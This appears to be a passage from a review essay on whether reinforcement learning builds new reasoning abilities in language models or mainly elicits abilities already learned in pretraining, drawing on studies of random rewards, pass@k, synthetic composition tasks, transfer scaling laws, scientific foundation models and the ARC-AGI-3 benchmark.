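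Although the change was only 4%, it nearly doubled the length of the answers. It also depended on the RL-trained model's choices. When the researchers used the base model's own top choice at the same positions after the same opening, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but at a few important points it would usually have made a different choice.

This partly fits an account by Venhoff and colleagues, in which base models can already reason and RL teaches them when to use each kind of reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) summarises this account and also cites evidence that models which already check their work and backtrack benefit from RL, while models without these habits struggle to. Choosing when to check or backtrack apparently takes more than a simple rule, since Zhang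 and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gains with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait".

### Why random rewards sometimes work

In 2025 Shao and colleagues found that RL could improve a model even when its rewards were random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B: random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and correct rewards by 29.1. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to solve these problems.

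Llama and OLMo 2 models, by contrast, gained little from random rewards or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and again found large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly reports that when training rewarded wrong answers, Qwen3-8B improved substantially, while a Llama model and an OLMo model still performed poorly.

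One explanation is that the Qwen models had seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark it couldn't have seen, only training with correct rewards gave stable gains. Some of the improvement may also come from the prompt format. "Reasoning or Memorization?" found that the Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat format, so training may partly have taught them to cope with it.

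Another explanation concerns clipping, which RL algorithms use to limit how far one update can change a token's probability. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping favours habits the model already has, such as solving maths problems by writing code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this bias doesn't explain the gains, and that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. The paper also links the gains to the model's strength, since a model that is usually right gives fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

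Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found improvements on newly generated arithmetic problems, which memorised answers can't fully explain. They ran RL from different points in the training of OLMo 2 7B. When RL started early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped. When it started later, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. When it started after mid-training had begun, some runs with random rewards improved greatly.

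To separate the model's effect from that of its practice material, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of a model on identical answers with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs, the version from the end of pretraining gained 0.6 points on average, while the version from shortly into mid-training gained 4.5. The later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%. That run shows that a large improvement was possible without informative rewards, but finding it required testing all 16 models on problems with known answers. The average gain is a better guide to what random rewards do by themselves. The difference between the two averages also suggests that how much RL can elicit depends on what developers put into mid-training.

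### How much can pass@k prove?

A model can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries 64% of the time. In 8,192 tries it would almost never fail. Real models don't guess evenly, and ProRL's first version still missed five of the 30 problems from 2024 in 8,192 tries. But a model with more varied answers gets more problems right by luck, and RL tends to make answers less varied. Some of the problems that models appear to stop solving after RL may therefore be ones they had only guessed.

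Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 school maths problems that it solved in under 5% of tries. On AIME, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge, compared with four of six for the RL-trained model. These samples are small, but guessing evidently doesn't explain most of the base model's successes. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass a whole set of tests. Wu and colleagues cite other work in which an answer counts only if its reasoning is also correct, and RL looks better by that standard.

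The checking program can also be too strict. In a palindrome puzzle, the starting model often put spaces between the letters, while ProRL, which had trained on this kind of puzzle, usually gave the expected format. Wu and colleagues had to make the checker accept other ways of writing a correct answer before they could compare reasoning, because otherwise a model that has only learned the format can appear to have gained an ability.

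A model that fails every time may still be able to succeed. If it fails 8,192 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 1 in 2,700. Fewer tries leave much more room for error. On colouring puzzles with 20 points, ProRL solved 88% on its first try. Its starting model solved 29% with 256 tries and 90% with 4,096. A researcher who stopped at 256 tries would have concluded that RL created the ability, but the results at 4,096 suggest that RL mostly elicited it.

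Contamination tends to bias results towards the elicitation view. A base model that has memorised solutions from its pretraining data may occasionally reproduce them, and they will count as reasoning under pass@k. Newly generated puzzles and invented arithmetic are better evidence because a model is much less likely to have seen their answers.

We could measure reach perfectly and still know little about usefulness. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries needs about 700 tries for an even chance of at least one success, and someone has to recognise it. A program can do that for arithmetic, but a doctor can't read hundreds of diagnoses to find the right one. An agent that sends emails or moves money may get only one try. For such work, making a 1-in-1,000 success dependable turns a useless system into a useful one.

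Reliability also takes knowledge, because picking out one answer in 1,000 requires about ten bits of information for each problem. A model that does this on problems it has never seen must have some general ability to tell good approaches from bad ones. The base model may already have had that ability without using it, which would fit the very small updates that Morris and colleagues found sufficient for school maths. But pass@k can't show this, because it relies on an outside checker to choose the answer. These results are therefore stronger evidence that pretraining supplies most of the parts of a solution than that it supplies most of the competence.

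Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, usually solving short problems without tools. Outsiders can't sample from the base versions of the leading closed models, so nobody has published the same comparison for them. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the RL methods of the time and suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might achieve more. Other researchers have reported that RL enabled models to solve problems their base versions couldn't, particularly when the models had already learned the basic skills that a new task combines.

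## When does reinforcement learning build abilities the base model lacked?

To show that RL has created an ability, researchers need to know what the model had learned before RL. The clearest evidence therefore comes from artificial tasks whose training data they made themselves.

### Merging small steps into larger ones

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small network only on puzzles made of letters. The puzzles use 20 letters and a fixed list of rules, each of which lets one letter stand for a string of others. Three of the rules are

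a = qs, q = nd, s = iq

Expanding a word means replacing one of its letters with that letter's string, and contracting it means doing the reverse. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of these steps, which weren't aimed at any result. In RL, the model received a word and a target letter and had to contract the word to that letter within 256 tokens, writing out each step. The reward was 1 if the steps were correctly formatted, each followed from the one before, and they ended with the target. Otherwise it was 0.

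Suppose the word is "ndiq" and the target is "a". One step at a time, the solution is

ndiq → qiq → qs → a

If there were room for only two steps, the model could shorten this solution by merging its last two steps and going straight from "qiq" to "a", which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. It could also contract "nd" and "iq" at the same time and go from "ndiq" to "qs", a parallel contraction. Either one saves a step, and the model can reuse it in any longer word that contains the same letters. Neither occurs in the pretraining data, where every line applies a single rule.

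The pretrained model solved 14 of 80 test problems when given 1,024 tries at each. Ten of those 14 were among the 16 problems short enough to solve by single steps within the token limit. It solved four of the 64 longer problems, and none in the two hardest of the five groups. After RL, the model could solve problems in those two groups with only 16 tries. During RL, it first became better at single contractions, then began to merge them, and finally settled on a stable set of merged steps. The researchers compare this to chunking, the process by which chess players come to see several pieces as one familiar pattern.

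Imitating successes worked less well. In rejection fine-tuning, the model samples several attempts, and training makes it copy the ones that earned a reward. This method improved the model at first, but then its progress levelled off. The reward depends only on the format and the final letter, so an attempt that contains a false step can still earn it, and the model then copies the false step along with everything else. The RL algorithm also learns from the failures. Whether it makes a particular shortcut more or less common depends on the sign of

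k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Here G is the number of attempts at a problem and n is the number that succeed, while k⁺ and k⁻ are the numbers of successful and failed attempts that contain the shortcut. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and a false shortcut occurs in one success and both failures. The result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so RL makes the shortcut rarer. Rejection fine-tuning imitates only the successful attempts, half of which contain the shortcut, so it reinforces the shortcut. With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would push the model in the same direction, which may be why imitation does well early on.

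RL also needed the right kind of pretraining. In the main experiment, the program that generated the data gave every available contraction four times the weight of an expansion, so contractions tended to follow one another. When contractions had low weights, the model never reliably learned to merge steps. To check whether it had seen too few contractions, Abdulsalam and colleagues made a dataset with as many contractions as one of the more successful versions, but scattered them more. RL on a model pretrained on this data did about as badly as with low weights. The model apparently had to see contractions in sequence before RL could teach it to merge them.

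In the letter puzzles each merged step is a fixed string, so the model might merely have memorised a list of rewarded rewrites. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with logic circuits and Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. A circuit computes true-or-false values in small operations called gates, for example:

g₁ = B XOR B
g₂ = A XOR g₁

XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so g₁ = B XOR B is always false and g₂ = A XOR g₁ always equals A. A step-by-step solution replaces g₁ with "false" and then g₂ with A. A merged step goes directly from A XOR (B XOR B) to A. The researchers gave the gates meaningless names, then used SFT to teach the model what each gate does and how to eliminate gates one at a time.

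After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that it could simplify one gate at a time within 128 tokens, but it rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 tries. After RL, with 16 tries per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four increasingly difficult groups of 40. All these solutions used merged steps, and every step passed an exact validity check. Each problem used new variable names, so the model couldn't have relied on memorised strings.

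How far the merged steps generalised depended on how similar the new case was to the training problems. The model correctly used the two merged steps that those problems had required in all 42 test circuits where they applied. It also simplified X OR (Y XOR Y) to X in seven of nine circuits, although its training had never required this. But it didn't simplify (X AND Y) OR X to X in any of the 11 circuits where it could have. Unlike the other simplifications, this one doesn't remove a part that always has the same value.

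The token limit made the longer problems hard in both experiments. With more tokens, the models might have solved many of them one step at a time before RL. RL created a more efficient procedure. That is still a gain in competence, because every model has limited space to work in and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They wrote 25 short functions that change a string of letters, with meaningless names such as "func_16". One removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another reverses the string. Applying these two in turn changes "tihess" to "tihes" and then to "sehit". They first trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by imitation to predict each function's output from only its name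 and the input string. They then used RL to reward the model for correctly predicting the result of applying one function to the output of another.

RL on pairs of functions raised the model's accuracy on combinations of three from about 5% to 30%, and on combinations of four from about 1% to 15%. The test used functions that the model had never combined during RL. RL on single functions brought accuracy on those to about 90%, but left it below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer combinations. A model trained to imitate its own successful answers on pairs reached only 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% for RL, and never exceeded 2.6% on combinations of three.

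On combinations of five functions, the RL-trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 points with one try to about 25 with 1,024 tries. On single functions and pairs, the lead shrank with more tries, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary maths problems. Yuan and colleagues infer that tests that a base model already does well on can hide new skills learned through RL.

The ability to combine functions also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. RL on the string functions, which included no Countdown puzzles, raised accuracy on puzzles with three numbers from about 17% to 35%. However, the model had learned the basics of Countdown by imitation before RL, and a model without this preparation failed completely.

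Part of the gain may have come from correcting a bad habit. Before RL, in more than half of its failures on combinations of three functions, the model ignored that the functions were combined at all. After RL on pairs, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were wrong predictions for a single function. Llama had surely seen nested functions in its pretraining code, but the imitation stage used only single functions and may have taught it to expect nothing else. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise the related concern that when the starting point is a large pretrained model, researchers can't easily tell new combinations from patterns that pretraining had already made available.

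Other experiments disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used their invented arithmetic to build problems in which the answer to one part feeds into the next. When SFT had included some two-part problems, RL greatly improved the model on problems with three to five parts. When SFT had taught only the separate skills, RL on the same problems did not improve the model. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) also found that the ability to combine steps came from SFT. In their programming tasks, SFT on a handful of examples that allowed no shortcut was enough to teach it. RL preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

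The studies do agree that practising skills separately isn't enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but nearly always failed on problems that needed both. He, Li and colleagues (*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2026) compared RL on single operations, such as inserting or deleting an item in a list, with RL on sequences of operations. RL on single operations gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences, whereas RL on sequences improved performance on both single operations and mixed sequences. The difference was greatest when a problem split into branches whose results the model had to combine later. On these problems, even models with nearly perfect scores on the individual operations soon scored almost zero as the problems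 grew.

One reason is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time gets 30 steps in a row right only about 40% of the time. It also has to continue from intermediate results that may never have appeared when it was trained on single operations.

### Practice at the edge of what a model can do

Whether the training problems are the right difficulty may explain why RL extends some models' abilities and not others'. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran RL on problems in different difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also right, so lucky guesses couldn't inflate the scores.

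On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised the score for one try but never the score for 128 tries (pass@128). RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the model had almost never succeeded. RL on much easier or much harder problems didn't have this effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend practising at the "edge of competence", on problems that a model usually fails on one try but solves within many. As the model improves, harder problems become suitable for practice.

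They also tested how much pretraining a model needs in a new setting before RL can extend a skill to it, such as from problems about a zoo to problems about a school. During pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in one setting but only two-operation problems in the other. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, RL failed to extend the skill to it, although half of the RL problems came from that setting. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The models needed some pretraining on the basic operations in each setting, but they didn't need to have seen long solutions in the second.

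The best-known attempt to extend an ordinary language model's abilities with RL is Nvidia's ProRL. Nvidia's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's long training widened the range of problems the model could solve, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank, and performance stagnated or fell. Zhang and colleagues point out that ProRL did well on artificial reasoning tasks where its starting model was weak. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods in their own experiments, but cite ProRL as a case where new methods seem to appear.

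The evidence from ProRL is mixed, however. Wu and colleagues counted more losses than gains, and the trained model's advantage on at least one apparently new ability mostly disappeared when the starting model got more tries. This makes ProRL weaker evidence of new abilities than the letter puzzles, where the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen.

RL can improve a model early in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and ran RL from checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL when the model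 had one try at each problem, even though RL alone used no worked solutions after pretraining. Mao and colleagues had found that even correct rewards hardly helped an early checkpoint of OLMo 2, and the amount of maths in the pretraining data may explain the difference.

On harder problems, the improvement from RL depended more on the pretraining data than on model size. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in maths and reasoning made it much larger. A model with four billion weights scored higher than the smaller one before RL, but RL didn't improve its score by more.

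Bansal and colleagues also found that RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that SFT, not RL, narrows what a model can do. This can't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, who saw narrowing even when RL started directly from the base model. But the pretraining data for the Qwen models in that study may have included many worked solutions, which could have had a similar effect to SFT. Also, 32 tries are too few to show that RL created an ability, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds of tries to match the RL-trained models.

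### Component skills and complete solutions

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these studies seem to contradict one another because their models were in different states before RL. Qu proposes two measurements to make before training. One is how often the model can reach a complete solution, given as many tries as the researcher can afford. The other is whether it can carry out each component skill when someone supplies the intermediate result and specifies what to do next. The score for component skills is the model's accuracy on the weakest of them:

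c(x) = min over j of q_j(x)

Here q_j(x) is the probability that the model correctly carries out component j of problem x. If a problem needs three skills and the model's accuracy on them is 99%, 95% and 40%, then c is 40%.

When a model scores well on both measures, RL amplifies solutions the model can already find. Yue and colleagues studied this case. A model that has the components but almost never reaches a complete solution is limited by composition. RL may teach the model to combine them, but only if the model succeeds often enough during training to earn some rewards. If a component is missing, the model is limited by acquisition, and developers may have to teach that component first, for instance through mid-training or SFT. Qu treats these regimes as regions on a continuous scale because the boundaries depend on the number of tries and the training method.

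To test the framework, Qu trained three small language models to change five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, which G turns into 12134. Each test problem combined two to four operations and included both F and G. Before RL, different copies of each model learned different things through SFT. The table shows how often each copy solved a combined problem on one try before and after RL. The results after RL are averaged over three runs.

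| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

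The two Qwen models that had learned F and G separately carried out each operation almost perfectly, yet they solved no combined test problem in 64 tries, before or after RL. Because they almost certainly never produced a correct solution during training, RL had nothing to reward. After just 100 examples of combined problems, they succeeded occasionally, and RL then greatly improved them.

Gemma improved without such examples. Before RL, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each, according to its training records. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 tries, which was apparently enough for RL to build on. Qu found this explanation only after seeing the result, so it needs a fresh test. But the result does show that a model can score zero on test problems and still learn from RL.

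The results support measuring complete solutions much more than measuring component skills. Models that had learned F and then seen 300 combined examples scored about zero when asked to do G alone, but they used G correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that testing component skills improves predictions. In natural tasks, researchers would also have to decide what the components are, since a mathematical proof, for example, can be divided in many ways.

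Still, RL needs a model to succeed occasionally, and this probably explains much of the disagreement about combining skills. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some pairs of functions when given many tries, so RL had successes to reinforce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a model without combined examples, then started RL on problems with at least three parts, where it may have had no successes.

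### How much of the competence comes from pretraining?

These experiments weaken the premise that most of a model's competence comes from pretraining, but they don't overturn it. Pretraining, sometimes with help from SFT, supplied the component skills in each setting (the single rewrites, separate functions and basic operations). RL then built some of the procedures that combine them, including some that the earlier model hadn't found in 1,000 tries. RL can also teach component skills, as AlphaZero's self-taught chess shows, but none of these language models learned one from RL that its earlier training had left out.

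How much of an ability comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning depends on the task. Recalling a fact or translating a sentence mostly requires the component skills. In a long calculation or a large software project, a model may be able to perform every operation and still be nearly useless until it learns to combine them. The first premise is therefore stronger for short tasks than for long ones.

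Procedures learned through RL also depend more on what developers choose to reward. Qwen3-4B learned the merged steps that its training problems required and a closely related one, but not a different simplification that would have been just as useful in other circuits. A developer who rewarded other tasks would probably get other procedures. But practice on strings also improved performance at Countdown, so some of what RL teaches is useful well beyond the rewarded task.

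Outsiders can't make these comparisons for the leading models, because companies don't publish the base versions or a record of the training data. Such a record would show which complete solutions, and which parts of solutions, a model had already been trained on. Even a company's own researchers would have trouble separating the abilities reinforcement learning built from those the base model already had, because mid-training often includes worked reasoning, and running a day-long software task 1,024 times would be very expensive.

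We also can't safely extrapolate from these experiments to much larger models, since most used models with 100 million to 8 billion weights. A larger base model probably has more component skills and can reach more complete solutions, which would leave RL with less to build. But the leading companies also run far more RL, on longer and harder tasks, where new procedures would matter most. We don't know which effect is larger.

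## Where does transfer from pretraining fail?

Sometimes hardly any of what a model learned in pretraining carries over to a new task, which leaves more for RL to build. The pretraining data may have lacked something the task needs, the model may have learned features that predict the data well but don't capture what produces it, or the developers may have adapted a capable model badly. These causes have different implications for the claim that pretraining supplies most of a model's competence.

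### Measuring transfer in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much pretraining on English text helps a model learn to predict programs written in Python. They trained some models on Python alone and others on 24 billion characters of text first. They then worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed, without the text, to reach the same loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

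D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of weights. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, the formula gives a D_T of 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Pretraining was therefore worth about 470 times as much Python as the model was given. The paper's chart puts this case nearer 1,000 times, so the formula is only a rough guide to a single model. With 100 times as much Python, D_T grows only 2.3-fold, and the multiple falls from 470 to about 11. Pretraining therefore helps most when data for the task are scarce.

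The formula gives nearly four times as much transferred data for the same model when half of the pretraining data was code in languages other than Python. Even so, Hernandez and colleagues conclude that training on Python itself is much better than training on those languages.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, which includes the amount of pretraining:

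loss = (G + A · p^(−a)) · f^(−b) + E

Here p is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants fitted to each task. More pretraining shrinks the term with A but does not change G, so pretraining can help no more than multiplying the fine-tuning data by ((G + A)/G)^(1/b). If G were a quarter of G + A and b were 0.5, even unlimited pretraining would help no more than having 16 times as much fine-tuning data. When G is large, only data from the task itself will help much.

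*Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) compares two ways of dividing training among six kinds of medical scan, one based on how much data each kind has and the other on how much the kinds help one another. The second works better for all six, but by very different amounts. On PET scans of the head and neck, which the paper calls an "island", ten times as much computing cuts the loss to 19% of its earlier value under the second method and 34% under the first. The paper attributes the larger drop to more direct training on those scans.

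### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining can also do harm. In the Python experiments, models with a million weights did better without pretraining once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The pretrained versions didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as models of that size could use well. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and suggest that pretraining had left the weights at a bad starting point. They didn't test whether other training settings would have fixed it, and they warn that large models might behave differently. Developers also have less need of pretraining when a task has that much data.

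In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a larger model. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction training, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% lower on several standard tests. They also found that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so even random changes of a fixed size do more damage.

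This seems to be mainly a problem of adaptation, since the model has the skill until fine-tuning disturbs it. Developers have continued to pretrain small models for even longer, as with SmolLM3's 11 trillion tokens. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining gained more from RL. But the result still qualifies the claim that models can be steered with little training, because a small amount of fine-tuning may reduce a model's general ability.

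### Predicting what a changed gene does

Single-cell foundation models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. One of them, scGPT, learns by filling in activity levels that are hidden from it. Researchers hoped such models could predict how switching one gene off or turning it up affects all the others, which would help in the search for drugs.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks on experiments that altered one or two genes. None of the seven did better than deliberately simple methods. One of these methods predicts the effect of altering two genes by adding the effects of altering each alone. If altering gene A raises the activity of gene C by 2 units and altering gene B lowers it by 0.5,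 the method predicts that altering both will raise it by 1.5. This method ignores any interaction between A and B, so a model that could predict such interactions should have beaten it.

*Systema* compares three established systems, including scGPT, with an even cruder method that always predicts the average activity of all the altered cells in the training data, whichever gene the experimenters altered. Over ten datasets, this method predicted the outcomes about as well as the three systems. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report a simple method that beats the best deep networks.

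Missing data probably explains much of the failure. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* points out that scGPT and a similar model, Geneformer, learned from unperturbed cells. Suppose two genes are usually active together. The first may control the second, or a third gene may control both. A model can predict either gene from the other without knowing which is true, but switching off the first gene affects the second only if the first controls it. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) finds that the foundation models' features contain little information specific to each perturbation. Its own method, designed to learn that information, beats several simple baselines.

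Researchers also disagree about how to score the predictions. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* treats the question as open, because foundation models do better on some newer measures. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) gives an example from simulated cells, in which the true relationships between genes are known. scGPT was pretrained on unaltered cells and connected to a newer network called STATE, and the combination was fine-tuned on perturbations. Its predictions of the main responses correlated at 0.70 with the true ones, but its error over all genes was larger than that of the crude average.

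The reverse task is to identify the gene responsible for a cell's alteration. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a test on cell types held out of training, in which scGPT and two other systems did little better than chance. Making a diseased cell healthy requires this skill, and being able to predict effects evidently doesn't guarantee it. Newer methods have made progress by using perturbation data and better designs, which gives little support to the idea that more pretraining on unaltered cells would be enough.

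### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In biology, the models had not seen the relevant experiments. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a case in which a simple law produced all the training data. They simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a network with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of positions. Its predictions of a planet's next position explained over 99.99% of the variation, even in solar systems it had not seen.

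The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton's law,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. After fine-tuning on a larger set of simulated systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. For one sample of systems the program found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. Each of five samples gave a different formula. A simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

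A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so pretraining didn't require the network to infer that mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary. They also simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses. The network failed to recover the law in both cases.

The board game Othello gave similar results. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a model that represents the board should treat those orders alike. The test gave each board a random label, fine-tuned models on 100 examples, then repeated this with new labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and one with random starting weights scored 0.71. The pretrained transformer scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart,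 and the other scored 0.84. Pretraining improved four other kinds of network on the first measure but made them worse on the second.

A network fine-tuned to draw the board often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the board it drew still allowed exactly the right legal moves. During pretraining, the network had only needed to predict the next move, so it could ignore differences between boards that allowed the same moves. Networks that did better on the two measures also learned to answer new questions about the board more easily, such as which player had more pieces.

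Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the orbit failure to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the network started with no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. A linear probe on the trained network's token features explained only 86% of the variation in true position. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

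Better input didn't fully solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions each network received. With 100 positions, a network's features encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly but the forces only roughly. With two positions, the features explained 99.9% of the variation in force but encoded the ellipse only roughly. The first network had in effect learned Kepler's description of orbits, and the second had learned Newton's. But the first predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately, so training for the best predictions would favour it.

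The reply has limits too. All the suns in these simulations had the same mass, and Liu and colleagues tested for forces with linear probes, not by fine-tuning on a new task as Vafa and colleagues had. Their solution also relied on knowing that Newton's law needs only the last two positions, and a developer looking for an unknown law wouldn't know what to restrict. Transfer failed in this case mainly because the features fitted the data without capturing its structure, and 20 billion tokens of further examples didn't correct that.

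### Things that rarely appear in the data

Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a simpler reason for failure, which is that models do worse on concepts that are rare in their pretraining data. They counted how often thousands of concepts, such as kinds of animal or aircraft, occurred in five collections of captioned images, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a bird adds ten points of accuracy, gaining another ten takes about 100,000 examples in total.

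The pattern held when the researchers controlled for how closely the test images resembled the training images. They also built a test from rare concepts, and models of all kinds did badly on it. Larger collections help because they contain more examples of rare things, but each equal improvement requires about ten times as much data as the last. The cause is missing data, and targeted training can be a much cheaper way to fix it than a larger web crawl. For example, further training on wildlife photographs helped SigLIP 2.

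### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the benchmark of the same name, a set of puzzle games designed to resemble nothing in a model's training data. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or select a cell, and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. A player scores well by finishing levels in few actions, so trying everything at random doesn't work. People could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored below 1% in March 2026.

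The report connects this failure to the training data. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if their base model knows enough about it and a program can check the results exactly. If so, novel games should have remained very hard. The table shows later results on the hidden games, which ARC Prize keeps from the public, and the public games, which are available to anyone.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What the model could use | Games | Score |
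|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best tested | Its own short notes | Hidden | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its own short notes | Hidden | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its own short notes | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its earlier reasoning | Public | 38.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | A program of the rules, which it writes and tests | Public | 95.4% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its own short notes | Hidden | 62.7% |
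| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its earlier reasoning | Hidden | 99.9% |

Much of the original failure came from how the testers ran the models. The standard software discarded a model's reasoning after every action and eventually dropped the earliest moves from its input. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning and summarising older material instead. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the benchmark while writing a sixth as many tokens, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

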